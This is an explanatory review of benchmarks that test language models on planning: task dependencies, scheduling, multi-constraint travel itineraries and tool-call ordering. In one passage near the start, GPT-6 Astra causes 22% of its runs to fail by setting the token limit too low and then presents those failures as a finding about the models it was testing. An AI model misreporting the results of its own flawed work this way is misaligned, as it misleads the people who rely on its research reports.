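Real work often has no scoring program. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. In the October 2026 round, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). On one task, planning research, the models could suggest promising directions but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could carry out.

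GPT-6 Astra also had trouble judging its own results. In a pilot experiment, it set the token limit too low for the models it was testing, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. These failures could have meant that the models were incapable or that the experiment was badly set up, but GPT-6 Astra reported them as an important finding about the models.

Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of benchmark results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard for an employee.

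A model that always submits its first plan performs at its pass@1 level, even if its pass@5 is much higher. A user or a program can easily ask for five attempts, but the extra attempts don't help if the model then picks the wrong one. Poor judgement is harder to fix, because a model may overlook a flaw in its plan for the same reason that it made the mistake. Another model could judge the plans, but it might overlook the flaw too if it had similar training.

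Even with a good way to score plans, a model has to generate one worth choosing. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to invent a better way to train AI systems. The agents could run experiments and measure the improvement, and used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Their best attempt achieved only 15% of the improvement from a method that human researchers had already found and the models had never seen. Ranking the candidates more accurately could not have closed that gap if none of them was much better.

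### When the user has to supply the weights

So far, "best" has had a fixed meaning, such as the shortest plan or the earliest finish. Many choices involve several aims that conflict. Suppose a model offers four plans for the same delivery:

| Plan | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A | €300 | 10 hours |
| B | €400 | 6 hours |
| C | €450 | 8 hours |
| D | €370 | 8 hours |

A customer who cares only about cost and time can reject C, because B is cheaper and faster. B costs €100 more than A and saves four hours, so it is better than A only if the customer values an hour at more than €25. A model that recommends A or B without this information is assuming a value for the customer's time.

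Asking for a price per hour still isn't always enough. Plan D never has the lowest total, because it beats A only if an hour is worth more than €35 and beats B only if an hour is worth less than €15. But a customer with €380 and eight hours to spend has to choose D, the only plan that meets both limits. If the model had kept only the plans that win at some hourly price, it would have discarded D.

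Some aims are harder to put a value on than an hour of driving. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI-generated research ideas with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. A study's design can be judged by how well it answers a given question, but choosing the question also depends on what someone thinks is worth knowing. AI may still be able to make that choice well, since Hall and Myers mention other analyses in which AI is already better than human experts at judging which experiments to run.

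A practical way to plan a project is to ask the model for several plans, use a program to reject those that break a rule, and have the model explain what each remaining plan gives up. The person planning the project then has to decide which sacrifice to accept, and may still prefer a plan that turns out to be less helpful than another.

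## Can they work out which steps depend on which?

When one step in a plan runs late, someone has to know which other steps it holds up. Some requests spell out the dependency, as in "don't paint the wall until the plaster is dry", and the model only has to follow the instruction. If the request just mentions plastering and painting, the model has to infer the dependency from what it knows about wet plaster. A model may follow stated dependencies well and still overlook unstated ones, so a good score on one kind is weak evidence of ability on the other.

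### A five-task project

Suppose a project has five tasks. The start columns count the days since the project began:

| Task | Days | Depends on | Earliest start | Latest start | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | A | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 4 | A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 2 | B and C | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| E | 1 | D | 9 | 9 | 0 |

A *dependency graph* shows each task as a point, with an arrow to each task that directly depends on it. Here the arrows are A → B, A → C, B → D, C → D and D → E. A *topological order* is any list that puts each task after everything it depends on. You can make one by repeatedly adding a task whose prerequisites are already on the list. If tasks remain but none qualifies, the arrows contain a loop and nobody can finish the project. This project has two topological orders, A-B-C-D-E and A-C-B-D-E.

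If different people can do B and C at the same time, each task can start as soon as its last prerequisite finishes:

earliest start of D = max(3 + 2, 3 + 4) = 7

D and E take three more days, so the project takes 10. The longest chain, A-C-D-E, is the *critical path*, and any delay on it delays the whole project. B has two days of *slack*, the amount it can slip without affecting the finish.

Now suppose B and C need the same person. They can no longer overlap, so the project takes 3 + 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 12 days, whichever comes first. A model that uses only the stated dependencies, which haven't changed, will still calculate ten days.

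When a plan comes with a formal description, a program can work out the dependencies by comparing preconditions and effects. *PIP-LLM* (2025) describes a planning system for teams of robots that does this. In one example, the robots have to open two fridges and put an apple in one and a lettuce in the other. Opening the first fridge doesn't affect any precondition for opening the second, so two robots can open them at the same time. A recipe or a project brief doesn't list its preconditions, so a language model has to supply them.

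### Recipes

*CAT-Bench* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could work out which steps depend on which, using 57 recipes whose dependencies people had already annotated. It asked 2,840 yes-or-no questions, such as whether step 8 must happen before step 10, and the answer to half of them was "yes". In a shortcake recipe, for example, the dough must go on a baking tray before the cakes can cool on a rack.

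The scores use a measure called F1, which combines precision and recall. For the answer "yes", *precision* is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of real dependencies that it finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When GPT-4o answered without explaining itself, it found 92% of the real dependencies, but only 53% of its "yes" answers were right, for an F1 of 0.67. It correctly answered "no" in only 19% of the cases without a dependency, and 71% of its "no" answers were right, for an F1 of 0.30. The overall score is the average of the two F1 scores, 0.49, which is no better than guessing.

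The best model in this setting, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.60 (the abstract gives the best score as 0.59). Most models did better when asked to explain their answer after giving it, with Gemini 1.5 Pro reaching 0.73.

Most of the models predicted too many dependencies. GPT-4o labeled 81% of the independent pairs as dependent. Lal and colleagues suggest that the models treated the listed order as a clue, since a recipe has to list its steps in some order even when a cook could swap them. The researchers then swapped the independent steps in each recipe and repeated the questions. GPT-4o changed its answer 52% of the time. A model that relied only on the listed order would have answered "yes" both times, so GPT-4o must have used something else too, perhaps what it had learned about the usual order of cooking steps.

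Some of the benchmark's labels may also be wrong. In one example, one step is to beat cream until it begins to thicken, and another is to add sugar and beat until stiff peaks form. Lal and colleagues treat the steps as independent because they think the sugar goes into the dough. But dough doesn't form stiff peaks, so the sugar almost certainly goes into the thickened cream, and a model that marked the steps as dependent would lose a point.

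OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.80. It was still slightly better at recognising dependent pairs (0.83) than independent ones (0.76), but this bias was much smaller than GPT-4o's. These results are from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

Lal and colleagues also read 50 of GPT-4o's wrong answers with their explanations. The largest group, 40%, involved indirect dependencies. For example, GPT-4o denied that cooling the shortcakes depends on mixing the flour, although the cook has to mix the flour before baking the cakes, and bake them before cooling them. This group may be less typical than it sounds, because GPT-4o's recall figures imply that in about three-quarters of its mistakes in this setting, it reported a dependency that didn't exist.

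### Putting shuffled steps in order

A newer test suggests that models still struggle to put given steps in order, even though the best of them can usually write an acceptable plan itself. In *StepBench*, Rahmani, Wu and colleagues (2026) shuffled the steps of 6,885 everyday procedures from the instruction website wikiHow and asked 12 models to restore the original order. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded on 63.0% of them. Its score fell from 86.8% for procedures with two steps to 33.1% for those with nine or more. When the same model was given only the goal and wrote its own plan, an automatic judge found no serious fault in 92.1% of the plans.

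Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which accepts only the original order. A nine-step procedure with three separate pairs of interchangeable steps has 2³ = 8 correct orders. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that other orders can be valid, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.1% score doesn't show that it misunderstood the other two-thirds of the long procedures. The 92.1% is also inexact, because the judge, a small model, agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 82.5% of the plans they checked.

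Models can do much better when a wrong order visibly produces the wrong result. In one part of *PBEBench* (2025), a model has to put two to five small programs in an order that turns the given inputs into the given outputs. GPT-5 succeeded 99.7% of the time. With so few programs, a model can try every order (120 for five programs), and most of the puzzles with a single solution had only two programs. Longer sequences were harder, and so were cases where one program creates material that another could have changed, but the other program has already run.

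### What an action needs, what it changes and what every plan must include

Formal tasks make it possible to test the knowledge behind dependencies piece by piece. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, wrote 1,040 open-ended questions of eight types, covering 13 planning domains. Three types are particularly relevant to dependencies:

- **Possible actions.** The model has to list every action whose preconditions hold now.
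- **Effects.** It has to list every fact that a given action would make true or false.
- **Landmarks.** It has to name a fact that every successful plan makes true at some point, other than a fact already in the starting state or the goal.

In the Paris–London delivery, "the package is in the truck" is a landmark, because the package can't reach London any other way. To check a proposed landmark, the researchers change the task so that no plan that makes the fact true can reach the goal. If a planner proves that the changed task has no solution, the fact is a landmark.

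Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, later used the same questions to test newer open models, including Qwen3.5-27B. These are the scores of that model and four that Kokel and colleagues tested:

| Model | Possible actions | Effects | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25% | 78% | 29% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 77% | 20% |
| o1-preview | 44% | 89% | 56% |
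| GPT OSS 120B | 0% | 79% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39% | 76% | 54% |

Across all eight types, most scores in the original study were below 65%. Scores for listing possible actions were low partly because one missing or extra action made the whole list wrong. With partial credit, o1-preview's score would rise from 44% to 57%. Kokel and colleagues also limited most models to 1,000 output tokens, and the GPT OSS models to 4,000. That is very little for a reasoning model, and it may be why DeepSeek R1 did worse than the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3, which scored 21% on possible actions. But the limit can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3.5-27B could write up to 32,768 tokens and still listed the possible actions correctly only 39% of the time.

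Huang and colleagues argue that the questions measure two separate abilities. One is working out what an action needs and changes, and the other is identifying landmarks and judging whether a fact or action is ever possible. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first but did little for the second. That makes sense, since an action's effects follow from its description, while whether something is a landmark depends on every possible plan.

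The results on landmarks don't fully fit this account. When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete, correct list of reachable states, it got better at finding facts that can never become true (from 57% to 70%) but no better at finding landmarks (54% without the list, 52% with it). A general method that carries lessons over from earlier attempts raised its landmark score to 65%. The study didn't include the strongest commercial models, so it can't show whether they have the same weakness.

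With step-by-step reasoning, the models in this study averaged 78% when asked whether a given fact was a landmark, where guessing would score 50%, but only 29% when they had to name one. CAT-Bench consists entirely of yes-or-no questions, so its scores probably overstate how well a model would find dependencies by itself. Someone planning a project needs the model to notice a missing dependency without being told which two steps to check.

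### Steps that can run in parallel

*Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning* (Lin, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could use dependencies stated in the prompt. Its benchmark, AsyncHow, has about 1,600 everyday tasks. Each prompt gives the steps, how long each takes and which steps must come before others, and the model must calculate the shortest possible total time. For the five-task project, the answer would be ten days.

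Without examples, GPT-4 gave the right time for 13% of the tasks. Three examples with worked solutions raised this to 66%, and it rose to 78% when the examples also showed the model how to write out the dependency graph before solving the problem. Most of the improvement therefore came from the worked solutions, and the graph added about 12 points. Lin and colleagues assume unlimited people and tools, so the benchmark has no cases like the one where sharing a person lengthens the plan from ten days to twelve.

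They also used GPT-4 to infer dependencies while building the benchmark. On everyday tasks that people had already annotated, GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.86 to 0.90, about the same as the human score of 0.89. But GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of just 0.67 for dependent steps in CAT-Bench when it gave only an answer. GPT-4 may have done better because it worked out the dependencies of a whole task together instead of judging one pair at a time. The tasks were also different, though, and the human annotations came from a dataset published in 2021, which GPT-4 might have seen in training.

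AsyncHow is now easy. In *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization*, four inexpensive models from 2025 and 2026, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, averaged 94.4% on it without a solver. But on the generated problems, accuracy fell from 96% with five actions to 5% with 100, even though the prompts stated every dependency. A correct schedule had to include every action, respect every dependency and finish in the shortest possible time.

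As in Tower of Hanoi, the error rate per step must have risen as the problems grew, because a constant rate would still give an accuracy of about 0.96²⁰ = 44% with 100 actions. One reason may be that the model has to find the *shortest* schedule, since models handle stated precedence almost perfectly in another scheduling test, R-ConstraintBench. Every extra branch adds another path whose durations the model has to add up and compare, and a schedule that respects every dependency still fails if it leaves an unnecessary gap on the critical path.

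### When one tool call needs another's output

An AI assistant that uses software tools has to deal with dependencies too. To cancel a customer's latest order, it may have to look up the customer, use the customer number to find the order, and then pass the order number to the cancellation tool. Each call uses the result of the one before, so the assistant has to make them in order. It can check the weather in Paris and London at the same time, because neither call depends on the other.

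Many tests of tool use leave out dependencies between calls. According to *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), tasks in the API-Bank benchmark typically need just one call. The paper's single-turn tasks from BFCL, another benchmark, can need several calls, but no call uses another's output. NESTful includes dependent calls, as does *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025), which has separate sets of parallel and sequential tasks. A high score on the BFCL tasks shows that a model can choose the right tools and inputs, but not that it can work out which calls depend on others.

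*ParaAgent* (2026) distinguishes *hard* dependencies, where one tool needs a value or state that another produces, from *soft* ones, where an ordering often makes sense but isn't required. In a library of 50,011 tools, a panel of language models identified 43,087 hard dependencies and 104,416 soft ones. An assistant that treats a soft dependency as hard wastes time waiting, which is the kind of mistake GPT-4o made with recipes. The opposite error leads it to call a tool without the input that tool needs.

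In 5,258 pairs of tools, the links run in both directions. For example, a customer record might lead to an order, and an order to the customer. Which call comes first depends on whether the user has supplied a name or an order number, so the model can't rely on a fixed list of links and has to work out the dependency graph for each request. A survey, *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), concludes that agents often fail on linked calls because they build the wrong graph, not because they pick the wrong tool.

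Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, measured how often this kind of mistake happens. In one setting, a model wrote a complete plan with all its tool calls before acting. In another, it saw the results of earlier calls and chose the next one to three actions. A language model judged the plans and recorded a "logic error" for invalid dependencies, a wrong order, missing prerequisites or circular reasoning:

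| Model | Whole plan: correct | Whole plan: logic errors | Next actions: correct | Next actions: logic errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 6.3% | 77.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 6.9% | 80.1% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 11.4% | 77.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 31.3% |

In whole plans, GPT-5 made far fewer logic errors than GPT-4o, and it broke an instruction or constraint (16.4%) more often than it made a logic error. When it chose the next actions, however, logic errors were its most common mistake. This is surprising, because a model that can see the earlier results has less to work out. The two settings mostly used different tasks, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but the results suggest that a model can see a tool's output and still not know what it can do next. Logic errors are also a broad category, and Sun and colleagues don't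 report how many of them were missed dependencies.

### Which dependencies do models miss?

Models are probably most likely to miss dependencies that no single sentence reveals. A stated dependency names both steps, and a direct effect follows from the description of one action. But a model has to connect several steps to see that cooling the shortcakes depends on mixing the flour. Likewise, the descriptions of tasks B and C may each mention the same person without mentioning the other task, so the conflict appears only when someone compares them. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 10 in a five-task project to 4,950 in one with 100 tasks. Direct evidence for this explanation is still thin, since the clearest examples of missed indirect links come from GPT-4o in 2024.

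Invented dependencies are easier to overlook than missing ones because the resulting plan still works. If a model wrongly makes C wait for B, the five-task project takes 12 days instead of 10, and a validator that checks only feasibility will accept the schedule. The validator may also fail to catch a missing dependency if the formal description leaves it out.

To look for both mistakes, a planner can have the model list what each step needs, what it produces or uses up, and which people and equipment it occupies. A short program can then draw the dependency graph and flag steps that need the same person at the same time. Someone who knows the work still has to check the list, because the program can't detect a need the model left out.

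## Can they satisfy many constraints at once?

A single broken constraint can make a plan useless, even if the plan meets all the others. As with errors over the steps of a long plan, a model that meets each of n constraints with probability p, independently of the others, meets all of them with probability pⁿ. With 15 constraints and p = 0.95, that is about 46%. To get nine out of ten plans right, the model would have to meet each constraint 99.3% of the time. The average share of constraints met can therefore make a model look much more dependable than it is.

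Real constraints aren't independent, though. Suppose a model breaks each of 15 constraints in 5% of its plans. If no plan breaks more than one, 75% of the plans have a fault and 25% are right. If the same 5% of plans break all 15, 95% are right. So a model that satisfies 95% of the constraints on average could get anywhere from 25% to 95% of its plans completely right.

Meeting one constraint can also make another harder to meet. *R-ConstraintBench* (Jain and Wetter, 2025) includes a sample problem in which a data centre has to move two server racks to a new building. Its one convoy carries one rack at a time and is unavailable from minute 41 to 88 and again from 169 to 203. Both racks can be ready when the convoy returns at minute 88. Rack 1's journey takes 33 minutes and rack 2's takes 58, so only one of them fits before the convoy stops again. Installing rack 2 takes 41 minutes and must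 finish by minute 300. If rack 1 goes first, rack 2 cannot leave until minute 203, and its installation finishes at minute 302 at the earliest.

| | Rack 1 travels first | Rack 2 travels first |
|---|---|---|
| First journey | rack 1, minutes 88–121 | rack 2, minutes 88–146 |
| Second journey | rack 2, minutes 203–261 | rack 1, minutes 203–236 |
| Rack 2 installed | minute 302, too late | minute 187 |

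Sending rack 1 first makes rack 2 two minutes late more than three hours later, although the choice looks sensible and breaks no rule at the time. A planner that checked each booking only when making it would not detect the mistake until the installation.

### Scheduling under several kinds of rule

Jain and Wetter built thousands of scheduling problems whose difficulty they could control. Their generator sorts tasks into layers and adds dependencies from earlier layers to later ones, skipping any that the existing ones already imply. Difficulty level 1 has one such dependency and level 200 has 200. The harder problems also have periods when a resource is unavailable, earliest starts and deadlines, and pairs of tasks that may not overlap. A solver confirms that each problem has a valid schedule. The model then writes a complete schedule in one response, without tools, and a program checks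 it. The schedule doesn't have to be the shortest.

There are ten problems at each level, and the score gives more weight to the harder levels:

score = Σ w_k F_k, where w_k = 2k / (200 × 201)

F_k is the share of problems solved at level k. Levels 101 to 200 carry about three-quarters of the weight, so a model that solves only the easier half of the levels scores about 0.25. These are the scores of five of the nine models, from August 2025:

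| Model | Dependencies only, five layers | All four kinds of rule | Data-centre move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.956 | 0.924 | 0.661 |
| o3-pro | 0.886 | 0.931 | 0.214 |
| Grok 4 | 0.982 | 0.183 | 0.483 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.899 | 0.289 | 0.282 |
| o4-mini | 0.608 | 0.259 | 0.028 |

The best models made very few mistakes when dependencies were the only rules. GPT-5 averaged 0.971 over all such problems, including those with two to four layers. Jain and Wetter conclude that the bottleneck is the interaction between different kinds of rule. This fits the results for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores collapsed when the other rules were added, but not those for the two leading models. GPT-5 lost very little, and o3-pro did slightly better with the extra rules.

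The extra rules may even have suggested an easy strategy, which is to run the tasks one at a time. In a sample problem with 12 tasks, nearly three-quarters of the 66 possible pairs aren't allowed to overlap. A one-at-a-time schedule obeys all these exclusions and every limit on shared resources, so it only has to fit the dependencies, deadlines and periods of unavailability. The sample problem has such a schedule. Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently didn't rely on this strategy, because forbidden overlaps made up nearly half of their violations.

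The data-centre problems use the same four kinds of rule, but GPT-5's score fell to 0.661 and o3-pro's to 0.214. Jain and Wetter attribute the change to the way realistic problems combine constraints, such as when several tasks need the same forklift around a maintenance period. But the instructions also changed. The abstract problems require a feasible schedule, whereas the data-centre prompt also mentions "minimizing total downtime", which the checker ignores. A model that tries to save time will pack the tasks closely together, which makes errors more likely. A high score on abstract problems may therefore not carry over to a realistic version, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

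### Job shops and building projects

Sharma and Sharma (2026), in *SCHEDBench*, took 1,132 problems from the libraries that researchers use to test scheduling programs and put them into English with templates. They tested 13 models, none with tools. GPT-5.5 did best, with valid schedules for 55.9% of the problems, and the average was 15.2%. GPT-5.5's results varied enormously between types of problem:

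| Problem | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job shop: jobs pass through machines in a fixed order | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Project, one way to do each activity | 57% | 23% | 4% |
| Project, several ways to do each activity | 82% | 57% | 31% |
| University timetable | 14% | 0% | 0% |

The perfect score on hard job-shop problems is less impressive than it looks, because they are called hard for the difficulty of finding the shortest schedule or proving that it is the shortest. A valid schedule is easy to write by finishing each job before starting the next. GPT-5.5 sometimes seems to have produced wasteful schedules of this kind. Across all the problems it solved, its median result was 10.5% worse than the best known, but its mean was 741% worse, so a few valid answers must have been extremely poor.

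The 4% is more surprising, because the same trick works for projects with one way to do each activity. These problems have no deadlines, so doing the activities one at a time, in any order that respects the dependencies, always gives a valid schedule. But GPT-5.5 was prompted for the shortest schedule, so it probably tried to overlap activities and lost track of how much of each resource was in use. If so, it might have done much better if told to find a valid schedule first and only then shorten it.

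Having several ways to do an activity makes a project harder to solve. Among problems with about 30 activities, GPT-5.5 solved 57% of those with one way per activity (the easy set) and 31% of those with several ways (the hard set). The table seems to suggest the opposite because the problems with several ways are generally smaller.

These results are a poor guide to how the models rank. Sharma and Sharma used default settings and don't report which models reasoned before answering, although they acknowledge that longer reasoning might help. They also told the models to output only the schedule. GPT-5.4 produced valid schedules for 3.7% of the problems, behind the much older Llama 3.3 with 4.9%. Since GPT-5.4 did very well on other planning problems at high reasoning effort, it probably did little or no reasoning here. The same may be true of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 8.9%.

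### The same problem in different words

Unlike a solver's answer, a model's might change with the order in which a client mentions the constraints. To test for this and other effects of wording, Sharma and Sharma rewrote 470 of the problems in several ways. One version shuffled the constraints, another changed the setting (for example, from a factory's jobs and machines to film scenes and sound stages), a third paraphrased the text, and a fourth combined all three changes. The numbers and rules stayed the same, and two people who compared 100 rewritten problems with the originals found no errors in meaning.

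The combined changes cut GPT-5.5's share of valid schedules from 84.0% to 61.5%. The average for all 13 models fell less, from 26.1% to 21.5%, partly because many of them had solved few problems before the changes.

To separate the effects of the three changes, Sharma and Sharma counted how many constraints each schedule broke per item scheduled. They also repeated each kind of rewriting with different random choices, since any two versions of a prompt may give somewhat different results. For five models, results differed more between the original order of constraints and a shuffled one than between two shuffles. The effect was largest in Llama 4 Maverick, with a median change of 0.116 violations per item, compared with 0.075 between shuffles. Shuffling increased violations on some problems and reduced them on others, so the order affected which problems a model got right more than how many.

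GPT-5.5 wasn't one of those five. Its median change was zero for every kind of rewriting, but because most of its schedules break no constraints, the median would stay at zero even if rewriting introduced violations in a third of them. The other figures suggest that paraphrasing affected GPT-5.5 more than shuffling did. Paraphrasing changed its violation rate on at least a quarter of the problems, while shuffling changed it on no more than about a quarter.

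With all three changes, GPT-5.5's score on projects with one way to do each activity fell from 82% to 20%, but its job-shop score stayed at 98%. The difference may come from how the problems express dependencies. The job-shop problems number the steps of each job, so their order is obvious in any wording. The rewritten projects express dependencies in many ways. Some sentences name the earlier activity first ("A must finish before B starts") and others the later one ("B cannot start until A has finished"). A model that reads even one of these backwards can produce an invalid schedule. Sharma and Sharma didn't test this explanation, but if it is right, putting the dependencies in a table with the earlier activity always in the same column could help.

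### Travel plans that are almost right

When planning a trip, the model also has to find out what many of the constraints are. *DEEPPLANNING* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 travel requests, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping requests. For travel, the model can search databases of trains, hotels, restaurants and attractions, and must produce an itinerary with times to the minute and a full budget. The budget arithmetic is easy to get wrong. In one two-day trip for three people, for example, the train fare counts three times, the hotel price twice (for two rooms) and each taxi fare once.

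The researchers gave each itinerary two scores. The first is the share of eight common-sense checks, such as opening hours, travel times and correct costs, that the plan passes completely. The second is 1 if the plan meets every personal request and 0 otherwise. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort averaged 88.5% on the first and 83.3% on the second, or 85.8% over the two. Only 35.0% of its itineraries were right in every respect.

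The conjunction formula comes close to predicting this. If the eight aspects and the personal requests were independent, at most 0.885⁸ × 0.833 = 31% of the plans would be fully correct. For Claude Opus 4.5, the same calculation gives 11%, but 22.7% of its plans were correct, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer plans than they would be if they were independent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran several models with and without reasoning. These are the shares of fully correct answers:

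| Model | Travel, no reasoning | Travel, reasoning | Shopping, no reasoning | Shopping, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.4% | 35.0% | 8.6% | 54.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.7% | 22.7% | 45.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.8% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 43.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.1% | 7.6% | 33.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 10.6% | 42.5% |

Reasoning helped in nearly every case. On travel, it raised GPT-5.2's share of fully correct plans almost ninetyfold, while the model's average over the two travel scores only doubled, from 42.1% to 85.8%. Part of the larger jump arises because a fully correct plan must meet every constraint at once, so gains on individual constraints compound. Claude Opus 4.5 gained nothing on shopping, where the answer had to match a single best basket, sometimes after working out which coupons could be combined.

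More reasoning doesn't always mean more searching. Claude Opus 4.5 made slightly fewer tool calls per trip with reasoning on (73 instead of 80) and got better results. GPT-5.2 at high effort made about 224 calls per trip.

Zhang and colleagues read 80 of Claude Opus 4.5's failed travel plans. They found 101 failures to make the plan work as a whole, such as overlapping activities, and 86 conflicts with limits that were in the databases but that the user hadn't mentioned. In one, the model tried to book a flight for four people when only two tickets were left. A model that checks only the user's requests would miss that mistake.

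### Is there a limit at about ten constraints?

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *WorldTravel* that models reach a limit at around ten constraints. Their 150 trips to European cities involve timed tickets, opening hours, minimum visit lengths and travel times. They also blocked some time slots so that often only one schedule works. For example, a museum in Berlin offers tours at 14:00, 16:00 and 17:00 and closes at 18:00. A thorough visit takes four hours, so it has to start at 14:00, and the rest of the day has to fit around it.

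GPT-5.2 did best when the information came as text, producing a feasible schedule for 32.7% of the trips. When it read the same information from screenshots of booking websites, it produced one for 19.3%. Five people with graduate-level education averaged 78% on a sample of 30 trips.

The argument for a limit comes from grouping the trips by the number of constraints on timing. In this table, the last column is what the conjunction formula predicts if a model meets each constraint 85.6% of the time, the rate that matches the first row:

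| Timing constraints | Feasible plans, average of ten models | Prediction with a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6–7 | 36.3% | 36% |
| 8–9 | 18.3% | 27% |
| 10–11 | 3.4% | 19% |
| 12 or more | 3.1% | at most 15% |

The actual decline is much steeper than predicted, so each constraint must have become harder to meet as the number of constraints grew. This would make sense if every fixed booking leaves less room for the others. GPT-5.2 did better than the average, with over 40% feasible at up to nine constraints and 13.5% at 10–11.

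Another result from the same study is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Wang and colleagues picked out the 30 trips with the most timed bookings, five in each, and called them the most tightly coupled. GPT-5.2 solved 36.7% of these, compared with 32.7% of all 150 trips. With only 30 trips, the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the extra bookings made the trips harder for GPT-5.2 to plan.

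The researchers also used those 30 trips to test whether models fail because they don't find the relevant information. They put every opening time, ticket slot and travel time in the prompt. GPT-5.2's score stayed at 36.7%, and the other four models' scores changed by a few trips at most. In the text version, the main difficulty therefore seems to be fitting the constraints together.

Ten isn't a general limit. Jain and Wetter's 12-task problem has dozens of exclusions as well as dependencies and deadlines, and GPT-5 did well on that set. In *PlanningBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a much gentler decline than Wang and colleagues did. They tested models on 467 planning problems of more than 30 types, from hiring to emergency response, with all the information in the prompt and a checklist for each answer. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning effort fully solved 63.4% of the problems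 with two to six checklist items and 40.0% of those with 15 or more.

If GPT-5.4 had met each item independently at its average rate of 92.35%, it would have solved only 30% of the problems with 15 items, and a smaller share of those with more. Some checklist items are probably easy to meet together, such as including every worker and naming every shift. Others cover almost the whole problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 38% of the problems with only one item. The number of constraints is therefore a poor measure of difficulty without some measure of how they restrict one another. A language model graded the answers, so the exact percentages are less certain than in tests that use a checking program.

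Zhao and colleagues attributed 15.1% of GPT-5.4's failures to omitted constraints and 65.5% to wrong calculations or assignments, such as giving a job to the wrong person. Repeating the constraints at the end of the prompt would do little to prevent the latter.

Training can help models satisfy more constraints at once. Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 300 of their generated problems, most of which had a single well-defined best answer. Its share of fully correct plans on TravelPlanner, a separate travel benchmark, rose from 28.9% to 46.9%. Training on a similar number of problems that people had written from scratch raised it only to 33.9%. The researchers think that clear best answers made the reward more useful, because a model can't get a high reward by meeting only the easy requirements. However, the generated problems also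 differed from the human-written ones in how the researchers chose and combined the constraints, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a single best answer.

WorldTravel's figures are also somewhat out of date. It tested models from 2025 at default settings and didn't report how much they reasoned. GPT-5.2 did badly without reasoning in Zhang and colleagues' test, so it might have done considerably better on these trips at high reasoning effort, and newer models might do better still.

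### Requirements that nobody stated

Someone who asks for a trip "with my wheelchair-using father" expects step-free access at every hotel without having to ask for it. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that includes such unstated needs. Its 533 solvable tasks use an invented but consistent database of flights, hotels, attractions and rental cars, and a program checks every plan. A request may mention up to three of 13 traveller types, such as families with children, disabled travellers, people with pets or photographers. The researchers specified which facilities each type needs. Every solvable task comes with a plan that gets full marks, so its requirements never conflict.

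GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right on 46.2% of the solvable tasks. Kimi-K2.5 came second with 17.1%, and the median of the 15 models was 6.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's most common failure was not meeting unstated needs, which happened in 53.7% of the tasks that had any. Its next most common failure, leaving too little time to travel between places, affected 13.3%. Not meeting unstated needs was also one of the two most common failures for every other model.

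Part of the difficulty is that a plan has to meet each traveller's needs separately for each kind of booking in each city. Three traveller types, two cities and three kinds of booking (hotel, attraction and car) can give 18 checks. A model that passed each check 95% of the time would pass all 18 only 40% of the time.

The researchers' list of needs is also open to question. Qi and colleagues expect an attraction for business travellers to have fast Wi-Fi and a photographer's rental car to come with "remote shooting support". Few real travellers would reject a plan for lacking these. In other ways the check is too lenient, because any one facility on the list is enough. A hotel for a disabled traveller passes if it has Braille signs but no ramp, which doesn't help someone in a wheelchair. The 53.7% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol didn't match the list, but much weaker evidence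 of how often its plans would be unsuitable for real travellers.

Qi and colleagues also report that reasoning didn't help in the one pair of models they could compare. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored 6.6%, against 17.1% for Kimi-K2.5. But these are different versions of the model, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. DEEPPLANNING provides far better evidence because it tested the same models with reasoning on and off.

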